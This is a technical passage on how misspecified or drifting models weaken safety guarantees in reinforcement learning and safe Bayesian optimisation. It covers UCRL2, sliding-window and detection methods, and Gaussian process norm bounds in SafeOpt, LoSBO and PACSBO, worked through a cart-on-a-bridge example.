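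This interval contains the average slip probability but not the probability under either condition, 0.02 or 0.30. A hundred times as much data would narrow it to 0.16 ± 0.0016, which is still far from both. If the checker's limit is a slip probability of 0.2, it will approve every crossing, including the icy ones.

Whether this is an error depends on how ice relates to the agent's choices. If ice comes and goes independently between crossings and is unrelated to anything the agent uses to decide, then 0.16 is the correct probability for the next crossing, and the model correctly describes the process as far as this agent can observe it. The slips follow the same distribution as tosses of a single biased coin, so no test on them could reveal that there are two conditions.

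In practice ice tends to last. Suppose it is either present or absent for a whole morning of ten crossings, and the cart's cargo breaks on the fourth slip. The model treats the crossings as independent and gives a 6% chance of four or more slips. The true chance is about 18%, nearly all of it from icy mornings. The model's average slip probability for one crossing is correct, but a proof about the whole morning also relies on independence, so it understates the risk by a factor of three.

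The agent's own choices can also change the mix. Suppose deliveries pay more on icy mornings, and a proposer that looks for high fees picks crossings of which 90% are icy. The slip rate on those crossings will be 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.272, well outside the interval. The confidence set no longer protects against the proposer's search, because "cross" has different dynamics on high-fee mornings than in the data.

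Measuring the ice and adding it to the state fixes this. With about 5,000 crossings in each condition, the intervals for the chance of a slip are 0.02 ± 0.023 when dry and 0.30 ± 0.023 when icy, so the checker approves dry crossings and rejects icy ones. But someone has to think of ice first. If ice lasts from one crossing to the next, slips cluster, which hints at the missing variable. The chance of a slip is about 0.28 after a slip and 0.14 after a clean crossing. UCRL2 ignores the order of its data, so it cannot detect this pattern, but a monitor that bets on each outcome using the previous one could.

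### Convergence to the best-fitting wrong model

The cart's estimate settled on 0.16 because that is the single number that best fits a mixture of dry and icy crossings. The same thing happens in general when a learner judges models by their likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed data. As data accumulate, the learner settles on the model that minimises

K(θ) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q_θ(x) ),

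where p is the true distribution of observations x and q_θ is the distribution according to model θ. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a model predicts on average. It is zero only if the model's predictions match the truth. If no model in the class reaches zero, the learner still settles on whichever comes closest.

A Bayesian learner also settles quickly on the best-fitting model. After n observations, the likelihood of the best-fitting model θ* exceeds that of another model θ by a factor of roughly exp(n(K(θ) − K(θ*))). Suppose an engineer believes that the bridge is either sound, with a slip probability of 0.05, or damaged, with a slip probability of 0.5. The cart crosses 100 times and slips 16 times, which is about 26 million times as likely if the bridge is sound as if it is damaged. A learner that started out undecided is now almost certain that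 the bridge is sound, and would certify that the slip probability is below 0.1. Both models are wrong, but more crossings will only make the learner more confident that the bridge is sound.

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on the models with the smallest divergence from the true process, and there may be more than one. Halbert White proved in 1982 that maximum-likelihood estimates also converge to the best-fitting wrong model. He also showed how to correct the error bars when the model is wrong, and many applied researchers use this correction. It makes the interval valid for the best-fitting value but does not bring that value closer to the truth.

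The best-fitting wrong model also depends on what share of the crossings were icy. The best single slip probability is 0.16 if half were icy and 0.272 if nine out of ten were. Two agents could collect unlimited data on the same bridge and still end up with narrow intervals that don't overlap, just because they crossed at different times of day.

A confidence set built from likelihoods keeps every model whose likelihood is within some factor of the highest. It always includes the best-fitting model, so it is never empty. UCRL2's set is never empty either, because it is centred on the observed frequencies. Checking for an empty set, the repair that Fulton and Platzer's learner needed, therefore can't detect misspecification with either kind of set.

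A test of absolute fit, which checks whether either model fits rather than which fits better, can help. If the bridge is sound, the engineer should expect about 5 slips in 100 crossings, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Sixteen slips is five standard deviations too many, so an engineer who uses this test will reject both models. On the icy bridge, the estimate of 0.16 passes the same test because the model gets the overall frequency right, even though it omits a variable.

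### A bridge that slowly wears out

Now suppose there is no ice, but the bridge is wearing out. The chance of a successful crossing falls steadily from 0.99 to 0.89 over 10,000 crossings. The average is 0.94, and the interval from all the data is 0.924 to 0.956. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for independent trials with different probabilities, so the interval is valid for the average, but it excludes the current value of 0.89.

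The upper end of the interval is 0.076, so a checker that accepts a failure probability of at most 0.1 approves the next crossing. The true probability is 0.11, having passed 0.1 at crossing 9,000. If the wear continues at the same rate, the upper end of the interval will typically not reach 0.1 until about crossing 15,400, when the true probability will be 0.16. By then the checker will have approved about 6,400 crossings that it should have rejected.

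This failure is easy to detect by comparing the two halves of the data. The success rate should be about 0.965 in the first half and 0.915 in the second, with error bars of 0.023 on each, so the intervals don't overlap. UCRL2 doesn't make this comparison because it pools all its data.

An obvious remedy is to use only the last W crossings. A shorter window is more up to date but contains less data. If the success probability falls by r per crossing, the average over the window is out of date by about rW/2, so the total error is at most

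rW/2 + √(log(2/δ)/(2W))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term grows with W and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best window of

W = (c/r)^(2/3), where c = √(log(2/δ)/2).

For the worn bridge, r is 0.00001 and c is about 1.63, so the best window is about 3,000 crossings. The total error is then about 0.045, with 0.015 from lag and 0.030 from chance. The total error is 0.056 with a window of 1,000 crossings and 0.066 with all 10,000.

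With the best window, the checker would usually start rejecting crossings at around number 6,000, which is 3,000 earlier than necessary, because it doesn't know the current value exactly. Unlike in a stationary environment, making more crossings doesn't help. The smallest achievable error is proportional to the cube root of r, so it stays at about 0.045 as long as the bridge keeps wearing at this rate. To halve the error, the bridge would have to wear eight times as slowly.

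The calculation also uses r, which the cart doesn't know. If the bridge wears ten times as fast, a window of 3,000 would lag by 0.15, and the claimed error of 0.045 would be much too small. The agent has replaced the assumption that the dynamics don't change with an assumption about how fast they change. The new assumption is weaker and probably more realistic, but past data can't prove it either.

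### Variation budgets and confidence widening

Jaksch and colleagues had already considered an environment that changes a limited number of times. If it has ℓ different versions over T steps, they restart UCRL2 from scratch at steps i³/ℓ², for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and obtain regret of order ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) DS√A. If a change occurs between two restarts, their proof counts every step between those restarts as lost. With two versions, the restarts are about 19,000 steps apart by step one million. If the bridge breaks just after a restart, the learner may mix old data with new for about 19,000 steps. The regret bound allows for those losses, but a cart might be destroyed before the next restart.

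Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, allow the environment to change a little at every step. They limit the total change with variation budgets. The budget for transitions is

B_p = Σ_t max over s, a of ‖p_{t+1}(·|s,a) − p_t(·|s,a)‖₁,

which adds up, over time, the largest change in any row of the table. The budget for rewards, B_r, is similar. On the worn bridge, the success probability falls by 0.1 in total and the failure probability rises by 0.1, so B_p is 0.2. The learner competes with a moving target. Its dynamic regret is the total reward it loses relative to the best average reward achievable under each step's own dynamics.

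Cheung and colleagues show that the natural approach, running UCRL2 on a sliding window, can fail badly. Their example has two states with two actions in each, like two islands that each have a ferry 1 and a ferry 2. At any time, either both ferry 1s are running or both ferry 2s are. A traveller who picks the right ferry always crosses in one step, so the diameter is 1 throughout.

In a window of 4,000 steps, the ferry 2s run in the first and third quarters, and the ferry 1s run in the second and fourth.

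1. In the first quarter the learner waits for ferry 1 on the first island, which isn't running. When the second quarter starts, ferry 1 takes it across.
2. For the rest of the second quarter it waits for ferry 2 on the second island, which isn't running.
3. In the third quarter it waits for ferry 1 there, which isn't running either. When the fourth quarter starts, ferry 1 takes it back.
4. For the rest of the fourth quarter it waits for ferry 2 on the first island, which isn't running.

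The learner has crossed twice in 4,000 steps. It estimates that ferry 1 sails about once in 1,000 tries and that ferry 2 never sails, so crossing appears to take about 1,000 steps when it takes one. In general, a window of length W can produce an estimated diameter of order W, even with only three schedule changes.

The confidence set doesn't fix this. With δ = 0.01, even the most favourable model in the set gives each ferry at most about a 24% chance of sailing, although one of them is certain to sail at every step. Cheung and colleagues prove that every model in the set has a diameter of at least order √(W/log W). Each count is accurate for the times when the learner tried that ferry, but the combined counts don't match the ferry service as it was at any step.

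Their solution is confidence widening, which adds a constant η to the L1 radius for transitions. With η = 0.4, the confidence set always includes a model in which a ferry has at least a 20% chance of sailing, so a crossing takes at most five steps on average in that model. This is unusual, since researchers normally try to make confidence sets as tight as possible. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, a longer version of the paper, note that the widening is unnecessary if, for every pair of states, some action always has at least a fixed chance of leading from one to the other. They show that some inventory problems meet this condition.

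With W and η tuned to known budgets, the dynamic regret is at most of order

D_max (B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4),

ignoring logarithms, where D_max is the largest diameter at any step. With fixed budgets, the average regret per step shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. In the stationary case it takes about four times as many.

### Learning without a known budget

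A designer rarely knows the budget, so Cheung and colleagues add a second learner on top of the first. It divides time into blocks, picks a window length and a widening for each block, and observes the reward. It treats each pair of settings as a bandit arm whose rewards can change, and gradually chooses the pairs that earn more reward more often. The regret bound is of the same order as when the budget is known. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) applies the same idea to a different family of learning algorithms.

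This method chooses the window that yields the most reward, but that window may not give an interval that contains the current dynamics. The method also never estimates the budget terms B_r and B_p, which appear in the regret bound, so an agent that doesn't know them can prove that the bound holds but can't compute its value.

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) introduces MASTER, an algorithm that runs many copies of an ordinary learner on overlapping intervals of different lengths. At each step it follows the scheduled copy with the shortest interval. It then checks whether a recent copy has earned much more than an upper limit that would hold if nothing had changed, which would suggest that some policy has become better. It also checks whether rewards have fallen far short of the learners' estimates. If either is true, MASTER starts again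 from scratch.

In many settings this achieves the best possible rate without knowledge of how much the environment changes. UCRL2's setting, in which the agent acts without resets, is harder. In the table, L is the number of changes plus one, Δ is the total amount of change, and the rates show only the dependence on L, Δ and T.

| Method | What it must know | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 with restarts (Jaksch and colleagues) | L | L^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
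| Sliding window with widening (Cheung and colleagues) | Δ | Δ^(1/4) T^(3/4) + √T |
| The same, with learned settings | nothing | Δ^(1/4) T^(3/4) + T^(3/4) |
| MASTER (Wei and Luo) | D_max | the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T |
| MASTER with learned settings | nothing | the same, plus T^(3/4) |

The cube root in the rate Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) arises in the same way as in the worn bridge example. If the environment changes by Δ/T per step, the best window leaves an error proportional to (Δ/T)^(1/3) at each step, and these errors add up to a total proportional to Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) over T steps.

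These rates omit large constants. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) works them out for MASTER, leaving aside the continuous setting. It proves that neither of MASTER's tests can fail, and so detect a change, unless the planned run is at least 1.24 billion steps long, which is 39 years at one step per second. With two actions and the settings that Wei and Luo propose, the minimum is 143 billion steps. On shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Its regret bound exceeds T, and is therefore vacuous, for any run of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps.

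This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the tests to detect changes in the environment. If a test doesn't trigger, that is normally weak evidence that the environment hasn't changed, but it is no evidence if the test can't trigger.

Gerogiannis and colleagues found in simulations that algorithms with a dedicated change detector did consistently better. *DAL* (2025) and *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) develop this into a general recipe that combines a change detector, a schedule of forced exploration and any good learner for stationary problems. The detector looks for changes in the rewards themselves, whereas MASTER looks for violated regret bounds. The 2026 paper reports consistent gains in nine settings, including over methods that are given the amount of environmental change in advance. All nine are bandit problems, in which actions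 earn rewards but there is no state for them to change. *DARLING* (2026) applies change detection to reinforcement learning, where actions also affect the state.

Detection seems the most practical of these ideas, but its forced exploration complicates a safety argument. An agent that has stopped using a bridge won't find out that the bridge's condition has changed unless it sometimes crosses. A proof-checking agent would need a proof that each test crossing is safe, based on data that may be out of date.

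### The next action under drift

Suppose a theorem limits an agent's dynamic regret to about √(LT), where L is the unknown number of changes in the environment. Any history the agent might have seen could have come from either of two environments, one in which nothing changes at the next step and one in which the bridge collapses. The agent has the same data in both, so it acts the same way. The collapse adds one change to L, and the theorem still holds. With T at one million, raising L from 10 to 11 raises √(LT) from about 3,160 to 3,320, which is more than enough to cover the loss of one cart. So a regret bound of this kind supports no claim about the next crossing.

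Knowing L doesn't help much. An agent that knows there will be at most ten changes can rule out a collapse only after establishing that all ten have happened.

A known budget B_p for the total change in the dynamics does support a claim about the current dynamics. Cheung and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their unwidened set contains the *average* of the dynamics over the agent's visits within the window. The dynamics at any two times differ by at most B_p, so adding B_p to the radius gives a set that also contains the dynamics at the current step and the next. On the worn bridge, an L1 budget of 0.2 means that the failure probability differs from its average by at most 0.1. The upper limit is then 0.06 + 0.016 + 0.1 = 0.176. This is correct, since the true value is 0.11, but too loose for a checker with a limit of 0.1.

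Enlarging the set only works for very small budgets. The L1 distance between two distributions is never more than 2, so with a budget of 2 the enlarged set contains every distribution and rules nothing out. A regret bound can be informative with much larger budgets, as long as the budget grows more slowly than T and the run is long enough. An agent that runs for years could have a budget in the thousands and an informative regret bound, and still be unable to use them to prove anything about its next step.

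Cheung and colleagues allow the set they widen by η to miss the current dynamics at some steps. Their proof shows that when it does, the environment must have changed by more than η within the window, and the budget limits how often this can happen. With a window of 500, η = 0.4 and a budget of 2, at most four non-overlapping windows can contain that much change. The regret bound covers the losses in those periods, but the agent can't tell when it is in one.

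A limit on the *rate* of change is a much better premise. If the failure probability rises by at most 0.00001 per crossing, the window of 3,000 gives an upper limit for the current crossing, and the limit for the next one is only 0.00001 higher. An engineer might be able to defend such a rate limit with measurements of how timber wears, but it would not cover a plank that snaps, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other trusted premise. Steady change also makes the regret bounds useless in the long run. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that if the environment changes by at least some fixed amount per step, the total change grows in proportion to T, and so does even the best possible regret. No algorithm can then make the average regret per step go to zero, but the rate limit can still support a proof about the next crossing.

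Cheung and colleagues also assume that the changes don't depend on what the agent does. The longer version of their paper gives a counterexample, in which an advertiser shows the same advertisement so often that it becomes stale and people stop clicking on it. They suggest adding the number of recent showings to the state, so that the effect becomes part of the dynamics instead of a drift. Adding a count of past crossings does the same for a bridge that the cart itself wears out. Without that count, the designers might measure the wear at ten crossings a day and record it as a daily limit on wear, which the agent could then use to prove that a hundred crossings a day are safe.

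## Gaussian process bounds that need a known function norm

A table of counts needs a finite list of states and actions. A cart that can cross the bridge at any speed up to 2 metres per second has infinitely many actions and will never try most of them. To predict what happens at an untried speed, a learner has to assume that similar speeds have similar effects. Gaussian process regression is a popular way to do this, and it has a high-probability bound on its prediction error. But the bound requires the designer to know in advance a single number that measures how complicated the unknown function is, and engineers have no reliable way to get it.

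### Predicting a function from a few measurements

Suppose f(x) is the cart's safety margin at speed x, meaning the distance in centimetres between its wheels and the edge of the bridge, minus the distance the designers require. A speed is safe if f(x) is at least 0.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

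k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. If ℓ is 0.5, the margins at speeds 1 and 1.1 have correlation 0.98, and those at speeds 1 and 2 have correlation 0.14.

After some measurements y, the prediction μ(x) and its standard deviation σ(x) follow from

μ(x) = k_N(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_N(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k_N(x).

K contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, k_N(x) contains those between x and each measured input, and λ is the noise variance the designer assumes. If the cart's measured margin at speed 1 is 4, with negligible noise, the predicted margin is 3.7 at speed 1.2 (standard deviation 0.38) and 0.5 at speed 2 (standard deviation 0.99).

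The measurements y do not appear in the formula for σ. The standard deviation at speed 1.2 would still be 0.38 if the measured margin had been 400. So a surprising measurement does not widen the error bars unless the designer changes the kernel.

The standard deviation also relies on the assumption that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. A safety argument concerns one bridge with a fixed f, so it requires a bound that holds for that f.

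### The norm of a function

Every kernel has an associated space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. It contains all sums of kernel-shaped bumps,

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

and the limits of such sums. The norm of f measures its size and complexity together:

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A single bump of height 4 has norm 4. Steep changes make the norm much larger. A function that equals 3 at one speed and −3 at another has a norm of at least 4.2 if the two speeds are far apart, but at least 12.4 if they are only 0.25 apart. This follows from a general inequality that *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses to extend safety from one input to its neighbours:

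|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′))).

The model class is the set of functions in the RKHS with norm at most B, where the designer chooses B. Realizability therefore means that f is in the RKHS and that its norm is at most B.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that belonging to a kernel's function space is much more demanding than being closely approximated by functions in it. Functions in the space of a squared exponential kernel can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval as closely as we like. But if f is outside the space, the norms of the approximations grow without limit as they get closer to f, so no value of B is large enough. Enlarged bounds can cover a function slightly outside the space only if we know how far outside it is.

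### The error bound

If f is in the model class, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x)

for every input x and after every number of measurements. For λ up to 1, we can use

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where R limits how heavy the tails of the noise are. For Gaussian noise, R is the standard deviation. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, proposed a formula of this kind because earlier versions were too loose or too hard to compute.

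The proof splits the error into the effect of the measurement noise and the error that would remain without noise, which is at most ‖f‖σ(x). The designer doesn't know ‖f‖ and replaces it with B. More data shrink σ but don't correct a B that is smaller than ‖f‖.

For the cart with its single noise-free measurement, β equals B. The lower limit on the margin stays above 0 up to a speed of 1.19 with B = 10, and up to 1.35 with B = 5. Using B = 5 is dangerous if the true norm is 10, because a function with that norm can equal 4 at speed 1 and −1.7 at speed 1.3, where the lower limit with B = 5 is 0.6.

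### Controlling a system with learned dynamics

The bound holds for all inputs at once, so it can serve as the first step of the three-step inference even when an untrusted proposer chooses the actions. Fiedler and colleagues demonstrated this in the 2021 paper with a simulated mass on a spring with unknown friction. A controller had to keep both state variables between −10 and 10 using control inputs between −3 and 3.

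Before learning, the friction term was known only to be between −7 and 7. The researchers measured it at 100 random points and computed a much narrower band with δ = 0.001. They used robust model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, leaves enough room for the worst disturbance in the band, takes the first action and plans again. The narrower band let the controller use much more of the permitted range. If the true friction stays in the band, the controller is guaranteed to meet every constraint and bring the mass close to its target, so it does both with probability at least 0.999.

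The researchers made the premise true by construction. They took an example from earlier work, replaced its realistic friction curve with a random function from the kernel's own space, and used the same kernel for learning. In common models of dry friction, the force jumps when the motion changes direction. Every function in the space of a squared exponential kernel is smooth, so no norm bound B holds for a force that jumps.

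### How SafeOpt decides what it may try

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, learns a score for each setting directly instead of learning the dynamics. It looks for the setting with the highest score without trying any that score below a threshold h. This is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model of an unknown function to choose the next experiment. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation.

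SafeOpt needs a set of inputs known to be safe and an upper bound L on the slope of f.

1. It computes the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every input and intersects it with all earlier intervals for that input.
2. It takes the lower end of the result, ℓ(x), as a lower limit on f(x).
3. It adds an input x′ to the safe set if some input x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.
4. Among the safe inputs that might have the highest score or might help to enlarge the set, it tries the one with the widest interval.

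If every interval contains f(x), so does their intersection. But if B is too small, an interval can exclude f(x), and the intersection then excludes it too. Suppose the cart's true margin function is the one above, with norm 10, and SafeOpt uses B = 5 and a correct slope limit of 20.

1. The cart measures a margin of 4 at speed 1. The slope limit adds the speeds from 0.8 to 1.2 to the safe set.
2. The interval at speed 1.2 is 1.8 to 5.6, but the true margin there is 0.2.
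3. The cart tries speed 0.8 and measures 6.4. The new interval at speed 1.2 is 0.3 to 2.4.
4. The intersection is 1.8 to 2.4. SafeOpt applies the slope limit to the 1.8 and accepts speeds up to 1.29, although the true margin is negative just above 1.21.

The slope limit was correct, but SafeOpt applied it to a wrong lower limit at a speed at which the cart had never been tested. The second interval would have corrected much of the error, but SafeOpt intersected it with the first and so kept the higher of the two lower limits.

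An empty intersection proves that at least one interval was wrong. If the cart had tried 1.2 next and measured 0.2, the intersection there would have been empty, exposing the error before an unsafe crossing. If it tries 1.29 first, the error is exposed only after an unsafe crossing. In the example, the intersection at 1.2 is wrong but not empty. The published listing doesn't test for empty intervals, so it needs an extra check, as Fulton and Platzer's learner does.

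A better check compares B with the smallest norm of any function that fits the data. With noise-free data, this minimum can't exceed the norm of f. The two measurements in the example require a norm of at least 8.2, which rules out B = 5 but not B = 9, even though 9 is also too small. As *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) notes, finite data generally give only an underestimate of the norm, because f could have a narrow spike between two measurements.

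### What happened when researchers used the wrong number

The theoretical β is often large, so programmers have usually replaced it with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) report that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of used such a shortcut, which removes the guarantee.

They tested the shortcut on random functions with norm 10, for which a valid β has to be above 10. For each of 100 functions, they generated 10,000 noisy data sets and checked whether the function stayed inside the band with β = 2. On average, a function left the band in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, but this count varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

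They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function with norm 10. With β = 2, it tried an unsafe input in 2,862 runs. With the rigorous β, the correct norm and δ = 0.01, it never tried one. With the same formula but the norm wrongly set to 2.5, it tried an unsafe input in 1,338 runs, or 13.4%, compared with the theorem's upper bound of 1%.

That function was the worst of the 100 they tested, as their summary of all the runs shows:

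| Setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm set to 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm set to 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm set to 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With the norm set to 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs is 0.86%. This average doesn't show that the guarantee holds, because the theorem limits the rate to at most 1% for *every* function in the class. The difference matters to an engineer, who has only one system, which might be the worst one.

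The other columns show why engineers can't choose a very large norm to be safe. Even with the correct norm, the intervals in nearly a third of the runs were so wide that SafeOpt could not extend its initial safe set. Doubling the norm raised this share to more than two thirds.

### A wrong length-scale

The designer also has to choose a kernel, and its length-scale may be wrong even if its general shape is right. Fiedler and colleagues showed in 2021 that a length-scale that is too short is much safer than one that is too long. A shorter length-scale allows more complicated functions, and for squared exponential kernels its function space contains every function in the space of the longer one.

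They conclude that the bound then holds unchanged, but this needs a small correction because a function's norm also depends on the length-scale. A single bump of height 1 and length-scale 0.5 has norm 1 in the space with length-scale 0.5. In the space with length-scale 0.2, any function that matches the bump at its peak and at a point 0.5 away has a norm of at least 1.15. So B may have to increase. For functions of one variable, multiplying B by the square root of the ratio of the length-scales is always enough, here a factor of about 1.6. In their simulations of this case, the true function never left the band, even without the correction.

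Choosing a length-scale that is too long is more serious, because the space may then exclude the true function. The researchers generated 50 functions with length-scale 0.2 and norm 2, learned them with length-scale 0.5, and repeated this on 10,000 data sets for each function. Some functions left the band more often than δ allows:

| δ | Average β | Functions that broke the bound too often |
|---|---|---|
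| 0.1 | 3.88 | 2 of 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.16 | 6 of 50 |
| 0.001 | 4.41 | 12 of 50 |
| 0.0001 | 4.64 | 13 of 50 |

Reducing δ by a factor of 1,000 widens the band by only 20%. That is enough when the model is right, because large noise errors are very rare. But the extra width does little to cover errors from the wrong length-scale, so as δ falls, the guarantee of coverage with probability at least 1 − δ fails for more functions.

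The results also depended on how the researchers generated the test functions. The standard method adds up bumps at random places, and none of the functions it produced broke the bound too often. All the failures came from a second method, which combines a fixed set of basis functions and produces sharper turns. A team using only the standard method could easily have concluded that a wrong length-scale does no harm.

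They also proved a robust version of the bound for a kernel that differs from the true one by at most a known amount at every pair of inputs. In the same experiment, the robust band contained every function in every run, but its average width was about 95. If the kernel has its usual height of 1, a function with norm 2 stays between −2 and 2, so anyone who knows the norm can draw a valid band of width 4 without any data. A band of width 95 is useless in practice, though the researchers describe the result as showing "some conservatism". The two kernels differ by as much as 0.59, so the band may be much narrower when the mismatch is small.

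In their 2024 experiments, Fiedler and colleagues also tested a length-scale four times too long with a different kernel. The bounds again failed often, but the published figures can't both be right, because the failure rate for the worst function (9.43%) is lower than the average over all functions (12.57%).

### Why the norm is so hard to know

In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues were fairly optimistic that engineers could turn their knowledge of a system into an upper bound on the function's norm, but they left the method for future work. By 2024, Fiedler and his coauthor Trimpe had changed their view. With Menn and Kreisköther, they went through the known formulas for the norm and found none that would give a usable bound in a realistic case.

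For many kernels, the norm is a weighted total of the strengths of the function's frequencies. High frequencies get much more weight, so a function that varies rapidly tends to have a large norm. But to calculate an upper bound on the norm this way, an engineer would have to know how strong every frequency in the unknown function can be. Other formulas express the norm as the largest value of some quantity over all finite sets of inputs, so any particular set gives only a lower bound.

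Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, apply this to controller tuning, where each trial runs on a real machine. They conclude that "at present" nobody can ensure that SafeOpt is safe in practice if its safety depends on the norm. SafeOpt needs the norm's value before the first trial, because an accident could happen during tuning. Many other kernel methods only need the norm to be finite, which may explain why few people had worried about its value.

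This conclusion seems right for commonly used kernels, but there may be exceptions. For example, if a system's equations are known except for a few coefficients, an engineer could calculate a limit directly.

### LoSBO uses a slope limit and a noise limit

The 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues proposes a different rule for the safe set, which they call Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. ("Lipschitz" refers to the slope limit.) Suppose the slope of f is at most L and the noise is never larger than E. After measuring y at input x, LoSBO adds every input x′ for which

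y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.

The proof of safety has two steps. The true value f(x) is at least y − E, because the noise is at most E. The value f(x′) is at least f(x) − L·|x − x′|, because of the slope limit. So f(x′) is at least y − E − L·|x − x′|, which is at least h. This conclusion always holds if the two limits are correct, so the argument needs no δ.

The proof does not use the Gaussian process. LoSBO still uses it to choose which safe input to try next, but a wrong kernel, norm or β can only make the search less efficient. This matches the suggester-verifier architecture, with the Gaussian process as the untrusted suggester and the inequality as the verifier. Programmers can go back to using β = 2, because safety does not depend on β.

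If the cart measures 4 at speed 1, with L = 20 and E = 0.2, LoSBO accepts speeds up to 1.19, the same limit that the Gaussian process bound gave with B = 10 and no noise. In the simulations, LoSBO never tried an unsafe input and failed to start in 0.018% of runs. It reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than SafeOpt did when given the correct norm.

These experiments don't test what happens when the slope limit is wrong. The researchers set each limit by calculating the test function's steepest slope and adding 10%, which nobody can do for an unknown function. If the true slope limit in the cart example is 40, the margin at speed 1.19 could be as low as −3.8. There is also no theorem that LoSBO will find a good setting, although it did in the experiments.

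The noise limit is easier to relax. Only errors that make the cart look safer than it is can cause harm. If the noise is Gaussian and E is four standard deviations, the probability that an error in that direction exceeds E is about 0.00003 per measurement, or 0.0006 over 20 measurements. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* derives high-probability noise limits for any noise one can simulate, but it still assumes the norm is known.

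### PACSBO estimates the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that the slope and noise limits in LoSBO are usually unknown too, and that estimating a slope limit is itself delicate. Their algorithm keeps the Gaussian process bound and estimates the norm while it runs. A neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, first estimates the norm. The algorithm then generates many random functions that pass close to the measurements and calculates their norms. It accepts the network's estimate if that estimate exceeds the average of these norms by a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

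In an example with a true norm of 1, the algorithm required estimates above 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. This limit gets tighter with more data, unlike a fixed guess.

Hoeffding's inequality shows only that the estimate exceeds the expected norm of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues assume that the true function's norm is no larger than this expected value, and they acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate the assumption. The random functions are sums of bumps whose heights come from a range that the designer chooses. If the range is too small, the functions' norms will be too small as well. The designer therefore still has to guess, now about the bumps instead of the norm, although this guess matters less as data accumulate. The 2024 paper also proves only that the norm estimate is large enough, not that the whole algorithm is safe.

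*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) proves safety under a new assumption, that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, the true norm is unlikely to be among the largest. With 1,000 random functions, the probability that it exceeds all of theirs is 1 in 1,001. The algorithm can therefore discard some of the largest norms (nearly 80 with the paper's settings) and use the next largest as its limit.

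The theorem then gives a safety probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, where 0.9 is for the norm and 0.99 for the noise. This bound holds only with 99% confidence over the draw of the random functions. A designer can require a higher safety probability, but an 11% chance of an unsafe trial is far too high for most of the uses that motivate SafeOpt.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the limit was too low for only two, well within the 10% that the guarantee allows. But the test functions were sums of randomly placed bumps, like the functions the algorithm generates, and the 2021 experiments on length-scales showed that a problem can easily go unnoticed on such functions. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum for 30 trials without a failure. That is encouraging, but if each trial had a 5% chance of failing, 30 successes in a row would still happen about one time in five.

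Tokmak and colleagues discuss the weakness of their assumption, which is that the true function is fixed and nobody can sample from whatever process produced it. They acknowledge that generating random functions amounts to choosing a prior, which puts them "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. The guarantee is then an average over functions that resemble the random ones, whereas the original theorem covered every function with norm at most B.

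The 2026 paper on superconvergence estimates the norm from the rate at which approximation errors shrink as data accumulate. It assumes that measurements are noise-free and can be taken safely anywhere, which is reasonable when a computer calculates the function offline, but not for a cart on a bridge, where measurements are noisy and some are unsafe to take.

### Which assumptions an engineer could check

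| Assumption | How data could refute it | Where a reliable limit could come from |
|---|---|---|
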